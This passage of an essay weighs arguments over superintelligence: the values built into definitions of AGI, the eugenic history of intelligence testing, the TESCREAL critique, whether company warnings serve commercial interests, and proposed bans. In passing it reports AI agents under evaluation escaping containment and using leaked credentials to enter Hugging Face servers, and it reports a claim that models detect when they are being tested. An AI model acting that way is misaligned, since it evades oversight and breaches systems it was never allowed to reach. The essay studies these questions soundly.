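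They are right that no definition of AGI is free of values, but a measurement can be objective even when the choice of what to measure reflects values. Official unemployment figures leave out people who care full-time for a relative, which is a choice about whose work counts, but whether unemployment rose last year is still a question of fact. Subasioglu and Subasioglu make the same distinction about their own proposal. They admit that their label, "True Intelligence", is evaluative, calling it "a flag planted in contested territory". Whether a machine meets their conditions, such as being able to revise what it knows without retraining, does not depend on whether anyone approves of it.

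### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the word "superhuman" does harm even when AI performance is measured correctly. At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns about losing control of AI, how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. "Aren't *we* more than that?" she asked. Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that the word treats a person as a performer of tasks, so anything that does them faster or more accurately seems to be more than a person. In her view, this devalues human agency and hides what people most care about in being human.

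Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable AI is dangerous in places such as critical infrastructure, and that governments urgently need to control it better. She says, correctly, that those arguments don't need the word "superhuman". A warning that a system could break into a power grid is just as strong if the speaker calls the system "better than any human hacker" instead of "superhuman".

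Her objection has less force against Bostrom's definition, which a machine could satisfy while being, in her phrase, "dark inside". But the definition covers "virtually all domains of interest", and performance is a poor measure of some things that interest people. If hospital patients rated an AI's bedside conversation above a nurse's, that would show that the AI is better at making patients feel cared for. But patients may also want someone to actually care about them, and no rating can show that the AI is better at that. A forecaster can exclude such things but should then say so, because "better than us at everything" suggests that they are included.

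### From Aristotle to the SAT

In the *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people are marked out from birth to rule and others to be ruled, and that the rulers are those who possess reason. He thought men had more reason than women, and people who worked with their minds more than those who worked with their bodies. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, starts from this passage and asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for. For most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, Europeans valued piety above intellect and based the right to rule on God or inheritance. Ranking people by intellect returned from the seventeenth century onward, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest.

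Nineteenth-century scientists measured skulls to confirm their existing rankings of races and classes, but by the middle of the century the attempt had failed because the facts did not fit. Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869) argued that mental ability is inherited and determines success in life. Galton also coined the word "eugenics" and wanted to discourage people he considered inferior from having children. By the mid-1930s more than 30 American states had adopted compulsory sterilisation laws, and eugenicists used intelligence tests, among other tools, to choose their targets.

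The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the modern intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed special education, and did not intend it for ranking everyone else. American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned it into a measure of innate ability. Lewis Terman of Stanford, who published the best-known revision in 1916, predicted that research would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". The US Army tested 1.75 million people during the First World War. Carl Brigham of Princeton, who went on to create the SAT, the American college entrance test, used the results to rank Europeans by race and placed Black Americans below them all. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

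Cave documents this history from the psychologists' own words and the work of historians. His claims about AI are more tentative. He suggests that people brought up to believe that the clever are natural masters will fear enslavement by cleverer machines. This might also explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford has observed, the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are affluent white men, since their privilege has long rested on a claim to superior intellect and they have the most to lose.

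That explanation is plausible, but Cave has no direct evidence for it. Affluent white men also held a large share of senior jobs in AI, which could explain why they were the ones talking about superintelligence. Cave's explanation is also too flexible, because the same fear of losing status could lead someone to insist that no machine will ever match a professor. Surveys could test it by asking whether people who value intellect highly worry more about superintelligence than others who know as much about AI.

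Cave's history also bears on the premise that intelligence brings power. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that even Galton thought achievement also took zeal and hard work, and that specialists in intelligence testing say their tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or charisma. The scientists' sentence is close to true by definition if "intelligence" includes all of these, but probably false if it means only what the tests measure.

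### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of AGI

A more recent history concerns the people who want to build AGI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, argue in a 2024 paper that a cluster of overlapping ideologies drives the race. Their name for it, TESCREAL, is an acronym:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
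- Extropianism and cosmism: humanity should settle space and create, or become, new kinds of mind.
- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence in the fairly near future.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism: a community that uses evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

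The abstract of Gebru and Torres's paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, traces the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises how they link an earlier and a later wave of eugenics to this cluster of ideologies. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society, according to a digest by Globaia. The digest adds that not everyone connected with the cluster holds all of its views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

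Gebru and Torres document who belonged to which movement and where its ideas came from. They infer that these ideas cause the pursuit of AGI, which is much harder to establish. The ambition to build a machine with human-level intelligence goes back at least to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, which was written in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay. The later vocabulary fits their account better, because it came from a small circle. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Goertzel was editing in 2002. To show that the ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI today, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that companies would have pursued something else without them. A company might want AGI simply because a machine that can do most jobs would be very valuable.

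One serious objection in their paper does not depend on the historical link between transhumanism and eugenics. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety, because nobody has specified what it is supposed to do.

### A family quarrel or a false grouping?

The most common reply is that TESCREAL lumps together people who disagree. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, compares two people whom Gebru and Torres place in the cluster. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Many effective altruists who worry about AI reject transhumanism.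 Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

Torres considers the split between such "doomers" and "accelerationists" a family quarrel, according to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Brennan partly agrees, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. A name for such shared assumptions can help outsiders, but Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of them as holding them all.

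The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen is no objection to Gebru and Torres if they are claiming that the debate about AGI rests on assumptions most people have never examined. But it nearly refutes the claim that the cluster pushes for AGI as a bloc, because Yudkowsky, one of its most prominent figures, wants the work stopped. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so on this policy Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

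Some of the critics have no stake in the movements. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who share many of Gebru and Torres's political concerns, list Gebru and Torres's paper among critiques of AGI that risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Historians have also been looking for more than one origin, and *An introduction to the history of AI* rejects the usual stories about a single founding moment and offers "plural genealogies", including the history of management. If AI has several origins, a disreputable one cannot by itself explain what the field is doing now.

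### When origins count

Each of these histories could be used to make a genealogical argument, which holds that a belief is suspect because of where it came from. Such arguments often commit the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the structure, but later experiments confirmed it. Cave avoids the fallacy. He says that the misuse of intelligence rankings does not discredit the whole science of intelligence testing, and he doesn't propose abandoning the word "intelligence".

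The origins of a belief do matter when people would have held it whether or not it was true. A stopped clock that shows three o'clock is no evidence that it is three, because it would show three at any hour. Suppose you give a claim a 20% chance of being true and then learn that a community believes it. If its members would believe the claim with 90% probability if it were true and 30% if it were false, your estimate should rise to 43%. If you learn from history that they would believe it with 90% probability either way, your estimate should stay at 20%. Discovering the bad origin cancels the rise to 43% but gives you no reason to go below 20%. It also doesn't affect any evidence that is independent of the community's belief.

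The premise that intelligence is a single quantity does worst on this test. Scientists ranked races and classes before they had measurements, and kept the ranking when skull measurements failed to support it. Terman announced in advance what he expected to find. Earlier generations' confidence in a ladder of intellect is therefore very weak evidence that one exists. But the general factor in AI benchmark scores, whatever its cause, comes from public data that anyone can reanalyse, and superintelligence could be possible even if intelligence isn't a single quantity.

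Values hardly affect the premise about trends. They influence which tasks METR chooses to time, mostly software rather than, say, nursing, but not whether an agent completes them. Outsiders who reanalysed METR's data also found roughly the same rate of growth.

The origins of people's views deserve more weight on the question of self-improvement because the evidence is so thin. Estimates of the returns to AI research allow for both an intelligence explosion and a slowdown, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and someone who has expected a singularity since adolescence may judge differently from someone who finds the idea absurd. This is a reason to discount both forecasters' confidence, but it doesn't favour either answer.

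The premise that intelligence brings power has two versions with different histories. Aristotle and the colonial powers claimed that the more intelligent *ought* to rule. Forecasters claim that a more intelligent machine would be *able* to get its way, which could be true even if the older claim is repugnant. But Cave's history undermines one kind of evidence for the forecast. Europeans treated their superior technology, including the weapons they conquered with, as proof of superior intellect. Anyone who now cites those conquests as cases of the more intelligent side winning is relying on the winners' own ranking of intelligence, made after the fact. The persuasion experiments of 2026 do not have this problem, because the researchers measured results in pence and percentage points.

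### Restating the claims as predictions

Restating a claim without the word "intelligence", as a prediction of performance on named tasks, can show how much the claim depends on the values in that word.

| Claim | Prediction about named tasks | What the prediction leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be more intelligent than people | AI will beat skilled adults at every task on a published list | Any overall ranking of minds, and whatever is not on the list |
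| Progress will continue | By a stated date, AI will complete half of a set of month-long software tasks | Whether those tasks are the ones that matter |
| AI will improve itself | With a fixed supply of chips and no human help, AI will double the efficiency of its own training, then do so again in less time | Very little |
| Intelligence brings power | With the same money and contacts, AI will win more contracts, votes or donations than skilled people | Whether it should have that influence |
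| AI will be more than human | None | The whole claim |
| Humanity should build superintelligence | None | The whole claim |

The first four claims still hold, although people with different concerns would list different tasks. The choice of tasks matters a great deal for claims that AI has just reached human level, but it matters less the further a system surpasses humans. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to outperform humans by a wide margin on nearly everyone's list, so the choice of list would hardly affect whether a system qualified.

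No experiment can settle the last two claims, and the critics' case is strongest here. Whether people should build such a machine depends on what they want from the future, and the people who now define AGI are mostly technical experts with unusual influence over it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that having these experts state their values openly would be enough. They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 89% of government reviews of the summary for policymakers come from developed countries. Lay readers of its work may also lack the expertise to work out how a different choice of values would change the figures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to take part in the decision, for example through citizens' assemblies. An assembly could decide which tasks matter and whether anyone should build a machine to do them, but it would have no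 special insight into whether the machine would work.

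## Is talk of superintelligence driven by the interests of those who promote it?

Much of the testimony that superintelligence is near comes from company leaders, who can profit when people believe it. An interest argument holds that a claim is suspect because of who gains when people accept it. Unlike the genealogical argument, which concerns the idea's origins, it concerns what people stand to gain from the idea now. Critics make four versions of this argument.

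- Investment: the prospect of superintelligence persuades investors and governments to pay for AI.
- Regulation: warnings about it lead to rules that protect the leading companies from competitors.
- Distraction: talk of future machines draws attention away from the harm AI already does.
- Inevitability: the prospect makes one future look unavoidable, so people stop asking whether they want it.

Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

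### September 2026

The dispute revived when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

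On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued them. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would dictate are giving customers less for their money (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They accept that a company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their lead lawyer also takes the danger seriously, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies govern its safety.

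On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". "It sounds much better," he said. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that in the same speech he likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and dismissed both.

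Trump adopted the term "superintelligence" but rejected the warnings about it, so using the term and giving the warnings can serve different interests. Anyone who says that talk of superintelligence serves the powerful should specify whether they mean promises of its benefits or warnings that it could be deadly.

### What investors hear

*The Myth of AGI*, a June 2025 essay by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender, argues that the term "AGI" is useful because it is vague. According to Hanna and Bender (2025), the term suggests that a program good at predicting words can also cure diseases and solve climate change, and helps "tech moguls" collect private and public money without having to account for it. The essay opens with a speech by Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, at the launch of Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. Son promised AGI "very, very soon"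 and superintelligence after that.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that a company building humanity's last invention can seem exempt from ordinary business measures. He thinks this explains why Microsoft would put $13 billion into OpenAI.

A figure from 2026 supports part of this. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has boasted of a total addressable market of $30 trillion (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). That is the revenue it could earn if it served every possible customer, and it equals about a quarter of what the world produces in a year. But a market that large doesn't require superintelligence. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), says investors are told that AI can do your job, so your boss can fire you, keep half your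 salary and give the other half to the AI company. An AI about as good as the worker it replaces would be enough for that. The charge that such talk serves to attract investment therefore fits talk of AGI better than talk of superintelligence.

Warnings from AI companies are harder to explain as salesmanship. Cal Newport, who also makes a technical case against superintelligence, calls them "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious manufacturers exist. No car company would say that, and Newport thinks AI companies shouldn't either.

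Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the warnings are "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds hype and feeds on it. The warnings imply that a machine that could destroy us must be very powerful, and so worth an enormous share of society's resources. This explains the difference from Ford, since a machine that might outwit its makers would have to be clever, while a truck fire isn't evidence of how much the truck can pull.

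Criti-hype is a possible explanation, but it fits opposite statements equally well. A critic can call a warning marketing because it makes the product seem powerful, and a reassurance marketing because it makes the product seem safe. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether investors pay more for shares in AI companies after prominent warnings. Seymour offers no such evidence.

He doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying, but he separately argues that they are wrong. He says a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Its "goal" is our description of a regular output, so it cannot cause anything. Whether this argument is sound doesn't depend on whether either man is paid for his work. It is also weaker than it looks, because a chess program can capture an opponent's queen without wanting anything. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation got past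 the barriers meant to contain them and used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to calling such agents "rogue", but they entered the servers whether or not that word is right.

### Rules that suit the incumbents

At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on AI on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their column and added one sentence suggesting that the companies may just want to secure their position and block new competitors.

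The second reading describes regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. Fixed costs are one way this can happen. Suppose the law requires outside audits that cost every AI company $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. An exemption for small developers would reverse the effect, so the outcome depends heavily on how large a company must be before the law applies to it.

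David Sacks makes the charge from the political right. He is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October he complained about a safety bill circulating in Congress that Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill covers models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

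He has a point about any fixed threshold. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today will cost $20 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. A threshold that rises as the leading models grow would avoid the problem. We can learn more about the bill's likely effect on competition by checking whether it contains such a threshold than by investigating Amodei's motives.

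Sacks's first response, in September, was blunter. In a post reported by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he said the companies could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing among themselves not to make it. He told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wanted to discipline them through product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than through a system of official approval.

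None of the companies wants to slow down alone. In July, employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If everyone races, all of them bear the risk, but a company that stops while the others continue loses its customers and reduces the risk only a little, so the companies have a coherent reason to ask for coordination. Members of a price-fixing cartel are in the same position, since each wants everyone to keep prices high and fears that a rival will undercut it. Sincere and self-serving companies would therefore both ask for permission to coordinate, and the request alone doesn't show which kind they are.

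The terms they ask for are more revealing. Karpf, who studies technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he says. But he objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

One of those proposals is to give outside evaluators desks inside each company. Karpf predicts that evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. A company would be harder to suspect of self-interest if it proposed rules that burdened it more than its rivals, or penalties set by others.

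By December the companies had little to show for their efforts. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes Washington losing patience with AI leaders and starting to see them as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. This failure doesn't show that the companies weren't attempting regulatory capture. But a company interested only in favours would presumably have changed its approach when the administration reacted so badly, so the persistence is modest evidence that the warnings are sincere.

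Critics on the left share much of Sacks's diagnosis and draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules. Hanna and Bender are concerned about too little regulation, and say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. (The Senate later removed it by 99 votes to 1.)

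On these accounts, the prospect of superintelligence has encouraged both too many rules and too few. Both are possible because promises and warnings push policy in different directions. But showing that a company is self-interested doesn't establish whether to regulate it more or less. The two camps overlap on liability, since Karpf also thinks the Federal Trade Commission could do more to hold companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

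### Attention for present harms

O'Sullivan's main concern is what he calls the abandoned present. Handheld devices in Amazon warehouses calculate workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. Moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch videos of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them, and many suffer psychological trauma. Police forces use facial recognition to identify protesters. He argues that governments could deal with all of this now, but that doing so seems almost quaint next to human extinction.

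O'Sullivan cites an American executive order, the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce and the European Union's AI Act as evidence that policy has followed talk of superintelligence. The order imposed its most forceful obligations on developers of very large models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. The European law regulates present harms, as O'Sullivan acknowledges, and devotes only a section to the systemic risks of large models. The British taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, is his best example because its work centres on extreme risks.

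The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate social effects such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various AI risks concerned them.

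Hoes and Gilardi found no evidence that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. People who read catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but remained as worried as before about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence that warnings don't crowd present harms out of readers' minds, at least after a few headlines. But O'Sullivan could still be right about time and money, which are scarce in a way that concern isn't. If a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year and devotes four to extinction, it has only six left for everything else. Researchers could test whether present harms lose out in this way by counting hearings, officials and research grants over several years.

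The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes a lull after the alarm of 2023, when people stopped talking about the end of the world and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. The lull offers a rough check on whether extinction talk was the main obstacle to rules on warehouse monitoring. If it was, those rules should have advanced during that period. O'Sullivan was still complaining of neglect in December 2025, which suggests that other obstacles matter more, such as the employers who benefit from the monitoring. The check is weak because people disagree about whether there was a lull. Sinha says safety fears have taken over public debate at least once every year since 2023.

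### One future

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has won by choosing the terms of the debate. He says audiences have spent years learning to accept that super-smart men make machines beyond ordinary understanding, and that technical advance is practically a law of nature. For Ball, the real counter-argument is about this framing, not the probabilities. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters says that prophets of doom and of abundance share the message that we have no choice. She is suspicious even of Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology view, because "normal" implies that technology always moves in one direction.

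O'Sullivan notes that experts have promised human-level AI in "a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. He thinks forecasts of five to 20 years persist because they are near enough to justify immediate investment but far enough away that forecasters won't soon be held accountable for them.

That fairly describes many older forecasts, but not the leading current ones. The median forecast in the largest survey of AI researchers now gives a much earlier date than before, and Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. A company leader who predicts AGI by 2028 will soon be accountable for that prediction.

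Amodei's writing supports the critics in one place and contradicts them in another. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the meeting of AI and political institutions to the hobbits' attempt to rouse Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei there treats the speed of AI as given and asks governments to catch up. In September, however, he asked the companies to change that speed, which makes no sense if progress is a force of nature. Critics can answer that the companies kept building. The companies' usual excuse is that someone less careful would build AI if they didn't, which is also what Newport's imaginary Ford says. That excuse is a prediction about rivals, and a law or treaty that bound the rivals too would make it false.

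O'Sullivan also argues that the prophecy is self-fulfilling, because money and young researchers go to the laboratories that pursue AGI, leaving too little for other kinds of AI. This may well be happening, but if belief in superintelligence attracts resources, it also makes superintelligence more likely, provided that people can build it at all. The argument therefore undermines the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence is a myth. O'Sullivan says that his case for democratic control doesn't depend on whether superintelligence comes.

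### People with little to sell

Defenders reply that the idea is older than the companies. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and O'Sullivan himself traces it to remarks by the mathematician John von Neumann that a colleague recalled in 1958. Bostrom's book came out the year before OpenAI was founded. Interest in the idea also helped bring the companies about. According to *The end is nigh*, a review by the journalist James Ball (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first to take superintelligent AI seriously and helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder.

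O'Sullivan says this doesn't explain why the idea now gets so much money and airtime. He credits donors in the effective altruism movement, who paid for research on AI safety and encouraged people to take jobs in government. That is a reasonable account of why the idea spread. Commercial or philanthropic money can explain how often we hear a claim without bearing on whether it is right.

Some people who issue warnings have also given something up. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. He called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" (New Statesman, 2026). Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain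 by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview with Mills (*Scoop*, 2026). He still has shares in OpenAI, though he accused that company too.

Philip Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher who resigned with a familiar message caused such a panic, and he objects that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. Part of this objection is about expertise rather than money, since training a language model teaches someone little about how armies, courts or power companies would respond to a dangerous model.

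Sincere insiders are also a selected group, and this may matter more than greed. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 researchers in a field expect superintelligence soon. A laboratory devoted to building it hires 80 of them and 20 of the other 900. Four in five people at the laboratory then expect superintelligence soon, but only one in ten in the field do. All of them are honest, but they agree only because of whom the laboratory hired. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He may be right about what they believe, but their belief may still be weak evidence about the danger.

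An insider's testimony is stronger evidence if they joined as a sceptic and changed their mind because of something they saw, or if they describe observations that others can check. Coxon told Mills that models now know when they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outside researchers can investigate that claim without trusting him.

### Who gains if superintelligence is a myth?

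A fair test has to ask the same question about the opposite belief. Plenty of people would gain from that one too.

| Group | What they gain if people think superintelligence is near | What they gain if people think it is a myth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading AI companies | Investment, recruits and a say in the rules | Lighter safety rules and less public hostility |
| Start-ups and their investors | Money for anything that looks like AI | No costly approval process |
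| Governments in the AI race | A reason to subsidise data centres | A reason to refuse international oversight |
| Researchers and authors | Grants for AI safety and readers for books about extinction | Grants for work on present harms and readers for books about hype |

Sacks has spent much of his career investing in start-ups, which he says the Anthropic bill would damage. Trump dismissed the warnings while rejecting rules that might slow American companies. Hanna and Bender end their essay by recommending their own book, *The AI Con*. Yann LeCun, who says that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI, has founded a company to develop an alternative. None of this shows that they are wrong, and Amodei's arguments should not be dismissed on such grounds either.

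Promoters of superintelligence have more money at stake than its critics, since investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies, far more than any critic will earn from a book. But much of that investment would also gain value if the public thought the risks were imaginary, because lighter regulation is worth a lot to the same companies. The companies therefore have a financial interest in telling investors that their AI will be enormously powerful and telling regulators that it is harmless. A company that gives both audiences the same account deserves more trust than one that doesn't. A prospectus is especially useful for comparing these accounts, because American law makes companies liable for materially false statements in the documents they use to sell shares.

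Calling the prospect of superintelligence a myth can also hurt the people who do so. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thinks the left will come to see this as "a generational mistake". Achiam has an interest in being taken seriously, but the warning doesn't depend on who employs him, because someone who wants workers to have a say in how companies use powerful AI has a reason to prepare for its possible arrival.

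### When motive matters

An interest argument should lower our trust in testimony when we can't check the claim and the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. As with a disreputable origin, this is a reason to give the testimony little weight, but not to believe the opposite, since a company that exaggerates whenever it can will sometimes be telling the truth.

Claims about self-improvement are the most open to suspicion of self-interest, because the important data is inside the companies. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rests largely on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a statement quoted by The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The writer SE Gyges, quoted by Karpf, says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

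Even if these criticisms are right, it isn't obvious which way to correct the estimate. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill might play down a dangerous acceleration, while one whose supporters fear AI might exaggerate it. The sensible adjustment is to widen METR's already broad range of possible speeds.

Statements that hurt the speaker's case deserve more weight. OpenAI published figures showing its agents fail most of their longer research tasks, and Google reported in its safety report that it found no significant acceleration of AI research overall. Both are better evidence than a speech to investors, although a company that fears regulation may also have reasons to play down its progress.

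A column in The Patriot Post is a strange case of the same kind. Erick Erickson accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, then reveals that he asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to put the argument together and that it wrote nearly all of the piece. Claude's output isn't an admission by Anthropic, and the column's figures need checking like anyone else's.

A person's motives for presenting evidence don't matter when others can check it without trusting that person. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want its Yang–Mills proof to be correct, but software verified the proof line by line. Outsiders could also check METR's time-horizon trend. The estimates of the returns to AI research would be just as uncertain if nobody had ever made money from AI.

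## Can policy act on the prospect without settling the dispute?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and Rost puts the number of signatories at more than 133,000.

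Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could sign the statement without giving anything up, since a ban on building something impossible stops nobody, provided that the ban covers nothing else. That condition is hard to meet. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is about as high a bar as Bostrom's, but legislators have to specify what engineers may not do before any such system exists.

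One response is to regulate something easier to identify than superintelligence. A bill drafted in March 2026 by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement among its findings and proposes a moratorium on new AI data centres. Data centres are easy to identify, but they may also run ordinary chatbots. The House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence itself early in 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September American and British legislators were backing bills to ban it.

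### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a different definition, which covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That describes AGI, and arguably some systems already on sale.

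The bill as introduced is narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But "most" is much weaker than Bostrom's "virtually all", and the system need not outperform humans by a wide margin. If a court excluded driving and house repairs from the earlier five-task example as physical work, the specialist AI would outperform the person in two of the three remaining domains and would be illegal as a superintelligence.

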